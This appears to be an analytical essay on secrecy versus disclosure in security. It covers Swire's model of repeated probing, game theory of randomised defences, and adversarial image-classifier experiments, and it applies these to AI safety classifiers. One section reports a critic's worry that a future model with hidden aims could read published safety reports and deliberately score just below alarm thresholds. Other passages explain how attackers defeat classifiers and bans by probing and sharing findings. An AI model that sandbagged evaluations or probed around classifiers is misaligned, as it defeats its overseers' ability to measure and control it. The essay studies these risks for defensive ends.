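Swire presented the 2004 paper to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where security specialists discussed software flaws. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) described his question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography. In *Security & Obscurity*, Dave Aitel (2004) of the security company Immunity argued that Swire had confused two meanings of "attack", namely studying a program for flaws and breaking into somebody's computer. A researcher who has a copy of a program can restore it to an earlier state as often as necessary, so a trap that freezes the program doesn't stop them, and one copy is enough. Aitel also complained that Swire had never defined "effective" and that the paper made no testable claims.

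Aitel acknowledged that researchers study web applications on other people's machines, but considered this one of very few exceptions. Safety classifiers that run only on their developer's servers now belong to that exception, because outsiders can study them only by sending requests, which the developer can count, record and refuse. If the developer releases the parameters, Aitel's objection applies in full.

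Defenders also have to guess how much attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, noted that Swire called this variable L and ranked it only as high or low. Shostack thought L was harder to estimate than Swire allowed, and pointed out that a defender who sets it too low, for instance by assuming that attackers will need weeks to work something out, will make bad decisions. Swire replied that L was often hard to estimate and that surveillance seemed the one clear case.

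A reply to Swire on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy accepts that secrecy makes more sense when probing is impossible or expensive, but argues that he slightly missed the point of Kerckhoffs's principle. Cryptographers also keep secrets, but they choose carefully which ones to rely on. They can calculate how much work it would take to guess a randomly generated key, but not a secret design. The post gives the example of a troopship, which a navy can't encrypt and so must protect by hiding its route. But the navy can choose a new route for every voyage, which makes the route more like a replaceable key than the post suggests. An enemy also gets few chances to test guesses about the route.

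### How long a secret lasts

Swire gave no figures, but the effect of repeated attempts can be calculated. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the secret, independently of the others. The secret then survives *n* attempts with probability 0.95^*n* and lasts 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average, counting the one that reveals it. After 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have been revealed, and its chance of surviving 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

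| Chance that one attempt reveals the secret | Average life, in attempts | Chance of surviving 100 attempts | Chance of surviving 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 37% |

Even the weakest secret in the table holds against a one-off attack 95 times out of 100, so an army can reasonably plan an ambush that depends on surprise. A public AI service, however, can be attacked many thousands of times. Testers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest classifiers, and a secret with only a 0.01% chance of coming out at each attempt would have about one chance in 400 million of surviving them all.

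The calculation treats the secret as coming out all at once, but a classifier reveals a little of it with each request it blocks or allows. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find a number between 1 and 1,000. Requests in ordinary language do not lie along a single line as numbers do, so learning how a classifier behaves takes far more questions, but each may cost almost nothing.

Attackers gain a lot by sharing what they learn. Suppose 50 people each make two attempts to extract a secret, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If they never communicate, about five will learn the secret. If they report everything to a common forum, there is a 99.4% chance that all 50 will.

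Changing the secret helps the defender by a comparable amount. If the defender never changes it, attackers who share what they learn will make on average only about 20 of their first 100 attempts without knowing the secret. If the defender replaces it after every ten attempts, that number rises to about 80. This assumes that knowing the old secret doesn't help attackers find the new one, which may not be true for a retrained classifier.

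The closest measurements are of attacks on software flaws, which are weaknesses rather than defences. Nandkumar's *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that attacks on secret flaws slowly become more frequent until someone publishes the flaw, then quickly decline. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics compared full with limited publication and found about the same total number of attacks, though attacks started and ended sooner after full publication. The slow rise is consistent with knowledge of secret flaws spreading among attackers. Much of the decline probably happens because users repair their systems, but publishing the details of a working defence prompts no such repairs.

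Developers can reply that they monitor use and ban accounts, so each attempt on an AI system puts the attacker's account at risk. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of revealing the secret and a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account will learn the secret before being banned about 34% of the time. With ten accounts, the chance rises to more than 98%. Bans therefore protect a secret to the extent that new accounts are expensive or hard to get, so they work much better for a service that checks customers' identity than for one that asks only for an email address.

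Bans also drive away honest users, since a chemistry student or a security researcher may set off a classifier several times in a week without meaning any harm, and a developer that bans quickly will lose some of them. Waiting for several suspicious requests before banning anyone gives attackers more attempts. The developer also has to recognise the attempts, and people who send harmless-looking requests to find out what gets through may go unnoticed.

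### The dispute over Anthropic's safety reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the most serious risks from its models. The new version relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe planned safety work, and on Risk Reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months. A critic who had spent five years catching criminals who spread malware through online advertising objected that Anthropic was giving its adversaries a manual. The critic wrote that people in that line of work never told the criminals how they had caught them.

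The critic was mainly concerned about AI systems themselves. The Risk Reports explain how Anthropic gathers evidence about dangers, evaluates them, escalates them within the company and responds. The policy also states some of the capability levels that would cause alarm, such as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a future model could learn all this before anyone tested it. If that model had aims it wanted to hide, it would know what its developers were looking for and could try to appear just below the threshold.

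In Swire's terms, a published report removes the first-time attack. A human attacker has to find and read the report, but every model trained on it starts with the information, so models don't need to pass it to one another.

The critic accepts that no such AI exists yet, and presents the argument as a warning about the security of Anthropic's operations. One reply is that Anthropic could keep publishing while its models are harmless and stop when they become dangerous. The critic answers that this relies on noticing the danger in time, when a hostile model would stay hidden for as long as it could. Anthropic would also be taking the same risk with each report, the critic adds.

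Another reply is that Anthropic could keep the documents out of its training data. The critic thinks this is unrealistic because the documents are on the open web and AI developers do not coordinate well enough. But Anthropic chooses its own training data, so it can leave out its own reports without other companies' agreement. Finding every article and forum post that discusses them would be harder, and a model that can search the web may still read this material after training.

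Defenders of the policy can also appeal to Kerckhoffs's principle. The critic replies that it may work for cryptography, where the mathematics holds even if the method is public, but that looking for a hostile AI is more like detecting fraud or malicious software, where the defender depends on knowing things that the other side does not. The comparison is partly fair, since a test for deception has no obvious key. But how much a disclosure gives away depends on its detail. The critic grants that Anthropic must have much finer thresholds that it does not publish. A model that reads that the company will worry about a doubling in the speed of research learns roughly what its developers fear, but not which tests they will run or what score would alarm them. A model that wanted to seem weak could do badly on purpose without having read any threshold, although knowing one might help it choose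 a believable score.

Anthropic's policy already allows some secrecy. It distinguishes public from private versions of the Risk Reports and lists public safety among the reasons for redaction. The critic still considers the public version too detailed, and objects that the private one could leak because outside reviewers and all staff with ordinary clearance can see it. The critic proposes sharing safety methods only with vetted organisations under enforceable confidentiality agreements. Many people would still see the details, though probably fewer than now, and the critic admits that this would make coordination across the industry harder.

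Keeping the threshold confidential would also make it harder for the public to check on the company. Anyone who reads a published threshold can ask whether a new model has crossed it and notice if the company later raises it. Otherwise, only the vetted organisations could do this, and their agreements might prevent them from telling anyone. The critic acknowledges that the tension between security and public accountability may never be fully resolved, but would choose security.

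## The case for publishing a randomised defence and hiding only the draw

The critic of Anthropic's safety reports wanted the company to share its methods with fewer people. A defender who picks at random among several defences can instead publish the odds of each and hide only the draw. The odds may stay the same for months, but the defender draws again each time. Game theory offers reasons to do this, and a small example shows the main one.

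### One guard and two rooms

A warehouse has one night guard and two rooms. The vault holds goods worth 3 and the storeroom holds goods worth 1. A thief who breaks into the guarded room gets nothing, and a thief who breaks into the other room takes everything in it. The owner loses what the thief gains, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the guard always sits in the vault and the owner says so. The thief goes to the storeroom, and the owner loses 1.

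Now suppose the guard picks a room at random each night, choosing the vault with fixed probability *p*. A thief who tries the vault finds it unguarded with probability 1 − *p* and then takes 3, so he gains 3(1 − *p*) on average. A thief who tries the storeroom finds it unguarded with probability *p* and then takes 1, so he gains *p* on average. If he knows *p*, he will choose the room with the higher average gain.

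The owner wants the better of the thief's two options to be as poor as possible. Raising *p* makes the vault less attractive and the storeroom more attractive, so the owner does best by making them equal. Setting 3(1 − *p*) = *p* gives *p* = 3/4. The owner then loses 0.75 on average, whichever room the thief tries.

| Chance that the guard is in the vault | Average loss if the thief tries the vault | Average loss if the thief tries the storeroom | Loss to a thief who knows the odds |
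|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The figures in the last column are for a thief who has read the odds. Even so, the owner loses less with odds of three to one than with a guard who never leaves the vault.

Publishing the draw, unlike publishing the odds, weakens the defence. Suppose the owner keeps the same odds but announces each evening where the guard will be. On three nights out of four the guard is in the vault, and the thief takes 1 from the storeroom. On the fourth night the guard is in the storeroom, and the thief takes 3 from the vault. The average loss is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5, which is twice the loss with a hidden draw and worse than not randomising at all. A thief who plans only one burglary and can choose his night can wait until the guard is in the storeroom and take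 3.

If a thief who cannot choose his night learns the draw on a fraction *f* of nights, the owner loses 0.75 + 0.75*f* on average. At one night in three the loss reaches 1, the same as leaving the guard in the vault, so an owner who expects more frequent leaks does better to leave him there. The draw is the key to this defence, so the owner can publish everything else but has to keep the draw secret.

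### Why the odds can be public

The thief can also randomise. Suppose he knows nothing about the guard and tries the vault with probability 1/4 and the storeroom with probability 3/4. If the guard is in the vault, he gains 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 on average. If the guard is in the storeroom, he gains 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. He can therefore secure an average of 0.75 against any arrangement the owner makes, however secret, so publishing the right odds gives him no more than he could already get.

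John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of options has such a number. The defender can choose odds that keep its average loss at or below that number even if the attacker knows them, and the attacker can choose odds that keep the defender's average loss at or above it even if the defender knows them. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that in such games the defender's best announced policy is the same as its Nash equilibrium policy, so the defender loses nothing by moving first and letting the attacker observe its policy.

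Secrecy can still help against a thief who plays badly. If he always goes for the vault because it holds more, an owner who secretly keeps the guard there loses nothing, while one who follows the published odds loses 0.75 on average. An owner who publishes the odds gives up the chance to exploit this mistake, but the average loss stays at 0.75 even if the thief turns out to be clever or to want something the owner did not expect. This is because the odds are calculated from the owner's own losses and give the same average in either room.

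### When announcing the odds helps the defender

Most conflicts over security are not exactly zero-sum. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker may care about the cost of an attack or the propaganda value of a target, neither of which need matter much to the defender. The defender also pays for guards and inspections, and the attacker gains nothing from this spending. In such games, the defender can do better by announcing the odds of each defence than by keeping them secret.

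For example, a tram operator decides on each trip whether to send an inspector, and each rider decides whether to pay. An inspection costs the operator 1, a paid fare brings in 2, and fines go to the courts. The operator's figures below match an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, and the rider faces the same choices as the second player in their game.

| | Rider dodges the fare | Rider pays |
|---|---|---|
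| **No inspection** | Operator 1, rider 1 | Operator 3, rider 0 |
| **Inspection** | Operator 0, rider −1 | Operator 2, rider 0 |

The operator saves 1 by not inspecting, whatever the rider does. If the operator says nothing about its plans, riders can work this out, so they expect no inspections and dodge the fare. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the operator a payoff of 1.

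Suppose the operator announces that it will inspect half of all trips, and riders believe it. A dodger gains 1 on half of trips and loses 1 on the other half, so dodging is worth 0 on average, the same as paying. If the operator inspects slightly more than half, paying becomes the better choice. The operator then gets 3 on trips without an inspector and 2 on trips with one, or about 2.5 on average. Announcing an inspection on every trip would bring in only 2. Announcing which trips will have inspectors would be worse, because riders would pay on those trips and dodge on the others, leaving the operator with an average of 1.5.

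Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir established the general result in 2010. A player who can commit to a randomised policy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game. Korzhyk and colleagues restate the argument. The player who commits, called the leader, can always announce the odds it would have used in the equilibrium. The other player's equilibrium reply is still one of his best replies to those odds. If he has several equally good replies, the argument assumes that he picks the one the leader prefers, so the leader does at least as well as in the equilibrium.

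The tram operator gains only if riders believe the announcement, and it has a reason to cheat every morning, since each cancelled inspection saves money. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, gives the usual reason for thinking defenders can make such promises. A defender acts every day, while an attacker can watch for a long time before acting, so the defender can build a reputation for keeping to its odds. Tram riders see inspectors often enough to notice if the operator stops sending them.

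### When the defender doesn't know who is watching

Some attackers strike without studying the defence first. The defender should use Nash equilibrium odds against them, because the two sides in effect choose at the same time. Against attackers who watch first, it should use the odds that work best when announced. In the tram game the two sets of odds differ completely, because the equilibrium odds of an inspection are zero. A defender who cannot tell which kind of attacker it faces seems to need two policies.

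Korzhyk and colleagues studied this in "security games", in which an attacker chooses one target, the defender spreads a limited number of guards over the targets, and more protection at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They proved that if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best announced policy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. The defender can then use the same odds whether or not the attacker can observe them, so it can publish them without having to change them.

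Security at Los Angeles airport meets the condition because each checkpoint or dog unit covers a single place, but air marshal scheduling does not, because a marshal who flies out must also fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four flights and one marshal, who can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 3 and 4. The attacker never finds flights 3 and 4 worth attacking. The defender would much rather the attacker chose flight 1 than flight 2. It scores 10 if flight 1 is attacked with the marshal aboard and 9 without, compared with −2 and −3 for flight 2.

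If the attacker is not watching, the defender gains nothing by guarding flights he will not attack, so the marshal always takes flights 1 and 2. The attacker then chooses flight 2 and the defender scores −2. If the attacker is watching, the defender should put the marshal on that pair only half the time, which makes flights 1 and 2 equally attractive to the attacker. If he then chooses flight 1, as the theory assumes, the defender scores 9.5.

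The difficulty would disappear if a marshal could guard flight 2 without guarding flight 1, because the defender could then steer the attacker towards flight 1 without leaving flight 2 exposed. Marshals could in principle fly one leg as ordinary passengers, but they would have to sit through a hijacking on that leg without intervening, and the attacker would have to believe that they would do so.

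These payoffs are artificial, and the problem seems to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated many games that broke the condition, and the announced policy was still an equilibrium strategy in almost all of them. It failed to be one much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, which is a serious limitation for defences that face coordinated attacks.

Announcing the odds also makes the outcome depend less on what the attacker knows about the defender. An attacker who has seen the odds can choose his best reply without knowing how much the defender values each target. In a simultaneous game, he would need to know those values to predict where the guards are likely to be. But the defender needs to know what the attacker wants in order to choose the best odds.

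### Models in which hiding something pays

Security forces often keep quiet about their plans anyway, and some game theorists have tried to explain why. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) collects reasons from earlier models why a defender might prefer secrecy or deception to disclosure. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) models a contest over several rounds. In each round the defender can tell the truth about its defences, say nothing or mislead, and the attacker updates his beliefs after seeing what the defender discloses and after any fight. In this model, secrecy and deception can be more cost-effective than honesty.

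*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which hiding resources helps the defender. A police station protects districts A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half, and the attacker knows these proportions. The station loses 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount.

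If the station openly shows how many units it has, its best option on one-unit days is to divide the unit's time equally between A and B, and it loses 6 on average. When it has two units, it can cover A and B on seven days out of eight each and C on one day in four. It then loses 1.5 on average, whichever district is attacked.

The station can instead put its second unit in plain clothes, so the attacker sees one unit every day. On two-unit days it puts one unit in A and the other in B. The attacker can't tell the two kinds of day apart, so he expects to gain 3 on average in A or B, half the 6 he would gain if he knew the station had only one unit. That is still more than the 2 he would get in C, so he attacks A or B, and the station loses nothing on two-unit days. Its average loss over both kinds of day falls from 3.75 to 3.

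Very little in this example needs to stay secret, although Guo and colleagues present it as a victory for secrecy over commitment. They assume that the attacker knows how often the station has two units and can work out that it disguises one of them. He doesn't know whether today is a two-unit day. The station could publish its whole policy, including the disguise, and lose no more than before. The example therefore supports hiding the draw, if the draw includes how many guards are on duty as well as where they are.

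Guo and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, a defender never does worse by being able to disguise resources. When the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, the defender can do better by being open. If the station would gain 8 from catching the attacker in district C, it should show both units on two-unit days. The attacker is then indifferent between the three districts, and if he chooses C, the station gains 0.5 on average, compared with 0 under secrecy. In random games with 20 targets, Guo and colleagues found that secrecy beat open commitment only when the payoffs were close to zero-sum, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is exactly zero-sum and 0 means that the two sides' payoffs are unrelated.

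#### Promises that nobody can check

Secrecy can also hurt a defender, because others cannot hold it to promises they cannot check. Conitzer studied partly visible defences, such as a guard who may stand at a visible post or at one of two hidden ones. Outsiders can learn how often the guard is at the visible post, but not how the guard divides the remaining time between the hidden posts.

In Conitzer's main example the defender has four options. If attackers can see none of its choices, its payoff is 2. If they can see all of them, it gets 6.5 by dividing its time equally between the two options with the highest payoffs. But if attackers cannot tell those two options apart, they would not believe a promise to divide time equally between them, because one always gives the defender a higher payoff than the other. The defender then has to use a worse mixture and gets 3.5. A defender who publishes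 odds that outsiders cannot check may therefore get little of the benefit of announcing them.

#### Revealing part of the draw

A defender can sometimes gain by revealing a little about the draw. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) uses air marshals as an example. Suppose there are 20 equally important flights and 9 marshals, so that each flight has a marshal 45% of the time. If an attacker targets an unguarded flight, he gains 1 and the government loses 2. If he targets a guarded one, he loses 1 and the government gains 1. If he stays at home, both get 0.

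The attacker expects to gain only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, but that is enough for him to attack, and the government loses 0.65 on average.

Now suppose the captain can announce after boarding that there is a marshal on the flight. The captain always does so when there is one, and does so 9 times out of 11 when there isn't. The attacker knows this rule. He hears an announcement on 90% of flights, and half of those announcements are true. Attacking after an announcement therefore gains him nothing on average, and Xu and colleagues assume that he then doesn't attack. He attacks only on the 10% of flights with no announcement, all of which are unguarded. The government's average loss falls to 0.2, while the attacker's average gain stays at 0.1.

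The government would do this only if it cared more about the outcome than the attacker did. Xu and colleagues prove that partial disclosure cannot help in a zero-sum game, because there is no outcome that both sides want to avoid. The scheme also requires the captain to lie at exactly the announced rate. If captains announced marshals on every flight, attackers would learn to ignore the announcements.

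The scheme is fairly safe if the attacker ignores the announcement, because he would then attack every time and the government would lose 0.65, the same as if the captain had said nothing.

### Attackers who see only a few draws

The tram operator's best policy is fragile because it leaves riders almost indifferent between paying and dodging. If the operator inspects exactly half of all trips, riders lose nothing by dodging, so the operator has no guarantee that they will pay. If they all dodge, the operator gets 0.5 on average, less than the 1 it would get with no announcement and no inspections.

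Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that this weakness is the norm. They call an announced policy unstable if the attacker has another reply that is just as good for him but worse for the defender. If both sides' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the defender's best announced policy is unique, and it is either a single fixed action and stable or a mixture and unstable. They also showed that the possible damage is seldom negligible. The theorem covers the tram operator's policy but does not affect the warehouse, because zero-sum games are always stable.

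Inspecting slightly more often than the tipping point helps. If the operator inspects 51% of trips, dodging is worse than paying, and the operator gives up only 0.01 in income. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in most games a leader can get as close as it likes to the best payoff this way, even if the other player breaks ties against it. But at 51%, dodging is only 0.02 worse per trip on average than paying, and some riders may not notice or care. Bulinski and colleagues therefore warn against moving too close to the best policy. At 60%, dodging is 0.2 worse than paying, and the operator gets 2.4.

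Riders may also misjudge the odds if they learn them by watching instead of reading them. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied followers who see only a limited number of draws and treat the observed frequencies as the true odds. They proved that in most games that are not zero-sum, a best policy that is truly random loses value with even the slightest uncertainty of this kind. They also recommend moving the odds a little towards safety, by an amount that can shrink as followers see more draws.

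The table applies this to the tram, where riders dodge the fare if they have seen inspectors on fewer than half of the trips they watched.

| Trips each rider has watched | Trips with an inspector | Riders who dodge | Operator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 38% | 1.75 |
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 2.21 |
| 100 | 50% | 46% | 1.58 |
| 100 | 60% | 2% | 2.37 |

An operator whose riders have seen only ten trips has to inspect far more often than the theory recommends. This is a reason to publish the odds, because a rider who trusts a printed figure does not have to estimate it. Confusing riders instead would gain the operator little, since Muthukumar and Sahai found that a leader benefits only to a limited extent from leading followers to misjudge its policy.

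In zero-sum games, an attacker's limited observation never hurts a defender that uses its best odds, and it sometimes helps because the attacker may choose a poor reply. The warehouse owner gains nothing from the thief's limited observation only because the thief's two options are equally good.

### Attackers who mislead the defender

Defenders usually need to know what attackers want before they can choose the best odds to announce, and they often try to learn this from what attackers do. An attacker who knows this can act to mislead them.

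Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with a poacher and two conservation areas, of which rangers can patrol only one at a time. Black-market prices change, so the poacher is equally likely to be either of two types. Type A gains 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, while type B gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if caught. The rangers gain about 1 by catching a poacher and lose 1 if a raid succeeds.

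Against a type A poacher, the rangers should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives them an average of 0.5 and the poacher 0. Against type B, they should patrol the areas equally, which gives them 0. If a type A poacher acts like type B for a season, the rangers will switch to equal patrols. He can then raid area 1 and gain 1 on average, while the rangers' average falls from 0.5 to 0.

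The rangers can remove this temptation by keeping the same two policies but shifting the equal patrols very slightly, so that a type B poacher prefers area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must then raid area 2, where he has little to gain, so he does better not to pretend. Across both types, the rangers average just under 0.25, almost as much as if poachers never pretended.

Finding the best policy against an attacker who lies about his aims is easy with two areas and two types of poacher but hard in general. Gan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can find even a roughly optimal policy in every game, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The defender can compute a good policy efficiently if it chooses the odds themselves at random and uses only policies under which attackers gain nothing by lying. The attacker has an easier task. *Optimal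 Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that, in games where the players take turns, an attacker can efficiently compute which false picture of his aims would benefit him most.

The warehouse owner is not exposed to this, because the three-to-one odds depend only on what the owner stands to lose. A defender who learns from attackers can often do better, but has to allow for attackers who know the defender is learning.

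### Randomised patrols in practice

Several American agencies have used these models to schedule patrols. Conitzer traces the first such use to Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California in 2007. At Los Angeles airport, a program called ARMOR randomised where police set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and which terminals got bomb-sniffing dogs. IRIS helped the Federal Air Marshal Service assign marshals to flights, and PROTECT planned the US Coast Guard's patrols in ports. Other systems have scheduled ticket inspections on public transport and patrols against poachers.

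The researchers described these programs openly in academic papers. Anyone could read what ARMOR randomised and how it calculated the odds, but not where the dogs would be on a given day. The theory did not require the agencies to publish their odds, because the modellers assumed attackers would learn them by watching.

This assumption suits the airport's checkpoints better than the air marshals. Anyone can drive past a checkpoint every day for a month and count how often it is staffed. Marshals travel in plain clothes, so they are hard to count, and their round trips also break the condition under which it makes no difference to the defender whether attackers are watching. If nobody can check how often marshals fly a route, the service is like Conitzer's defender, who cannot build a reputation for what others don't see.

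Checkpoints have the opposite problem, because they reveal the draw as soon as the police set them up. Until the checkpoint moves, an attacker with a scout on the road is like the thief who reads the evening notice. Police can limit this by moving checkpoints often. If a defender makes a new draw for every event, as an AI developer might by choosing among classifiers at random for each request, seeing one draw doesn't help an attacker predict the next.

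The evidence that randomised patrols work comes mostly from models. Researchers usually score a policy by the defender's expected payoff against a simulated attacker, often in randomly generated games, as Guo and colleagues did. This measures how well the policy performs if the model is right, but not whether real attackers study patrols or whether the agency has valued each target correctly.

The Coast Guard project went further. Eric Shieh and colleagues, who built PROTECT, reported in 2012 on its use in the port of Boston. They compared its patrol schedules with ones officers had drawn up by hand, and had a team of mock attackers assess the patrols. Mock attackers can judge whether patrols look predictable, which is useful because people are bad at being random on purpose, but they don't have to decide whether to risk their lives on an attack.

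Actual attacks are too rare to settle the question. A port with no patrols and a 5% chance of being attacked each year would still have a 77% chance of going five years without an attack. Fare dodging and poaching are common enough to count, but the number of people caught is hard to interpret. It can rise because patrols have improved or because there are more offenders, and it can fall because patrols deter people.

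## How much attackers gain from knowing the defence

A thief who plays well gains nothing from learning the odds that the warehouse owner has set. But real attackers may guess badly, and disclosure can then help them a great deal. Its value to them is the difference between how they do with the information and without it, measured in successful attacks or in the hours and money that each success takes. To measure this cleanly, researchers could have two groups of attackers with equal skill and budgets attack the same defence, and tell one group more about it than the other. They could repeat this at each level of disclosure, from revealing only that a defence exists to revealing its full parameters.

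### Telling attackers that a model is hardened

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied the lowest level of attacker knowledge, where attackers learn only whether a defence exists. They tested image classifiers, models that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier mislabel it, such as calling a dog a cat. Researchers have hardened many classifiers against such pictures, but this usually makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the hardened models labelled 87.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 94.0% for the unhardened ones.

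The attackers in this experiment cannot see the target model or practise on it. Each uses a stand-in model to alter a picture, then submits the picture to the target once. The attacker must choose a hardened or an unhardened stand-in, and usually does better with the kind that matches the target.

Fenaux and colleagues tested nine published attacks on 181 models, 18 of which served as stand-ins and the rest as targets. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a harder set with 1,000 categories. The table shows the share of pictures that the targets mislabelled, averaged over the nine attacks. The figures are from the paper's short AAMAS conference version.

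| | Unhardened target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10**, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| Attack built on an unhardened model | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Attack built on a hardened model | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| **ImageNet**, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Attack built on an unhardened model | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Attack built on a hardened model | 31.3% | 32.3% |

Hardening itself makes the biggest difference. But against a hardened CIFAR-10 target, an attacker with a hardened stand-in model raises the target's error rate by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for an attacker with an unhardened one.

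The attacker doesn't need to know how strong the target's defence is. In experiments on CIFAR-10, researchers built attacks using ten hardened models as stand-ins for the target, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent link between the stand-in's strength and the attack's success.

Fenaux and colleagues then used these error rates as payoffs in a zero-sum game. The defender decides whether to harden its model, and the attacker decides which kind of stand-in to use. In one version they choose at the same time, and in the other the defender announces its choice first. The difference between the attacker's results in the two versions is how much the defender loses by disclosing.

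Nine attacks on two image datasets gave 18 cases. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of them, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. In the other seven, the defender's best policy was a fixed choice that a clever attacker would have predicted, so announcing it did no harm. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

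### Attackers who guess wrongly

Fenaux and colleagues also worked out how attackers would do if they could use only unhardened stand-ins. On CIFAR-10, these attackers could make hardened targets mislabel at most 16.89% of pictures, compared with 29.47% for attackers who could also choose a hardened stand-in, a gap of 12.58 points. On ImageNet, the gap was 4.22 points.

These gaps are much larger than the defender's loss from disclosure because they concern a less capable attacker. Disclosure gives an attacker an advantage of at most 1.04 points over one who hasn't been told the defence but reasons well, because the second attacker can largely guess it. In the 11 cases where disclosure hurt the defender, the defender's best policy was to harden the model at least 78% of the time, so a hardened stand-in was already a good choice for the attacker. An attacker loses the 12.58 points by never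 considering that the target might be hardened.

According to Fenaux and colleagues, specialists made this mistake in earlier benchmarks by building such attacks only on unhardened models, and so greatly underestimated the danger to hardened ones. But an attacker who can submit two pictures can easily correct the mistake by trying one built on each kind of model.

The value of secrecy therefore depends mainly on how many attackers would guess wrongly, which the experiment does not measure. Suppose one attacker in ten would use an unhardened stand-in unless told that the target was hardened. On CIFAR-10, hiding the hardening would save the defender about 1.3 points on average, more than in any of the 18 cases where attackers reason well.

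The experiment also leaves out other ways of learning about a defence. Fenaux and colleagues excluded attackers who send the target many trial pictures, arguing that a limit on requests would mostly stop them. They also excluded attackers who have the model's parameters, because companies guard these closely. Users of a chat service can usually make many attempts, so they may need a disclosure less than the attackers in this experiment did.

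### A fixed choice and published odds

In the version of the game with an announcement, the defender can only commit to always using the hardened model or never using it. This restriction explains the defender's entire loss from disclosure, as shown by the case of VNI-FGSM, one of the most effective attacks on hardened models, on ImageNet. The first two rows of the table come from Fenaux and colleagues' results. The last row is a new calculation from their payoffs, since their paper does not include it as a policy the defender could announce.

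| Announced policy | Errors if the stand-in is unhardened | Errors if the stand-in is hardened | Errors caused by an attacker who knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hardened | 58.16% | 34.84% | 58.16% |
| Always hardened | 30.01% | 36.41% | 36.41% |
| Hardened 78.5% of the time | 36.07% | 36.07% | 36.07% |

An attack built on a hardened model causes a slightly lower error rate on an unhardened target (34.84%) than on a hardened one (36.41%). The defender therefore gains a little by sometimes using an unhardened model, as long as it does so rarely enough that attackers don't switch to unhardened stand-ins. If *q* is the share of the time the defender uses the unhardened model, the attacker does equally well with an unhardened stand-in (left) and a hardened one (right) when 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*). This gives *q* = 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%.

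When the two sides choose at the same time, the error rate is also 36.07%. The defender loses 0.34 points by announcing that its model is always hardened, but nothing by announcing odds of 21.5 to 78.5. Announcing the optimal odds also loses nothing in the other ten cases, because von Neumann's minimax theorem applies to these zero-sum games.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from hiding whether its model is hardened. Their payoffs support hiding which kind of model is in use on each occasion, but not hiding the odds of each kind. If attackers always knew which kind they faced, the error rate under these odds would be 0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41, or about 41.1%, and the defender would do better to harden its model all the time. Randomising stops being worthwhile if attackers learn which kind they face on more than about one occasion in 15.

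The odds also have to suit the attacks that people use. If the defender chose these odds for VNI-FGSM but the attacker used OPS, another of the nine attacks, with an unhardened stand-in, the error rate would be about 39.8%. The defender would have risked more than three percentage points to gain a third of a point. A defender who is unsure what attacks exist may therefore prefer to harden the model permanently and disclose this.

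### Defences that failed against informed testers

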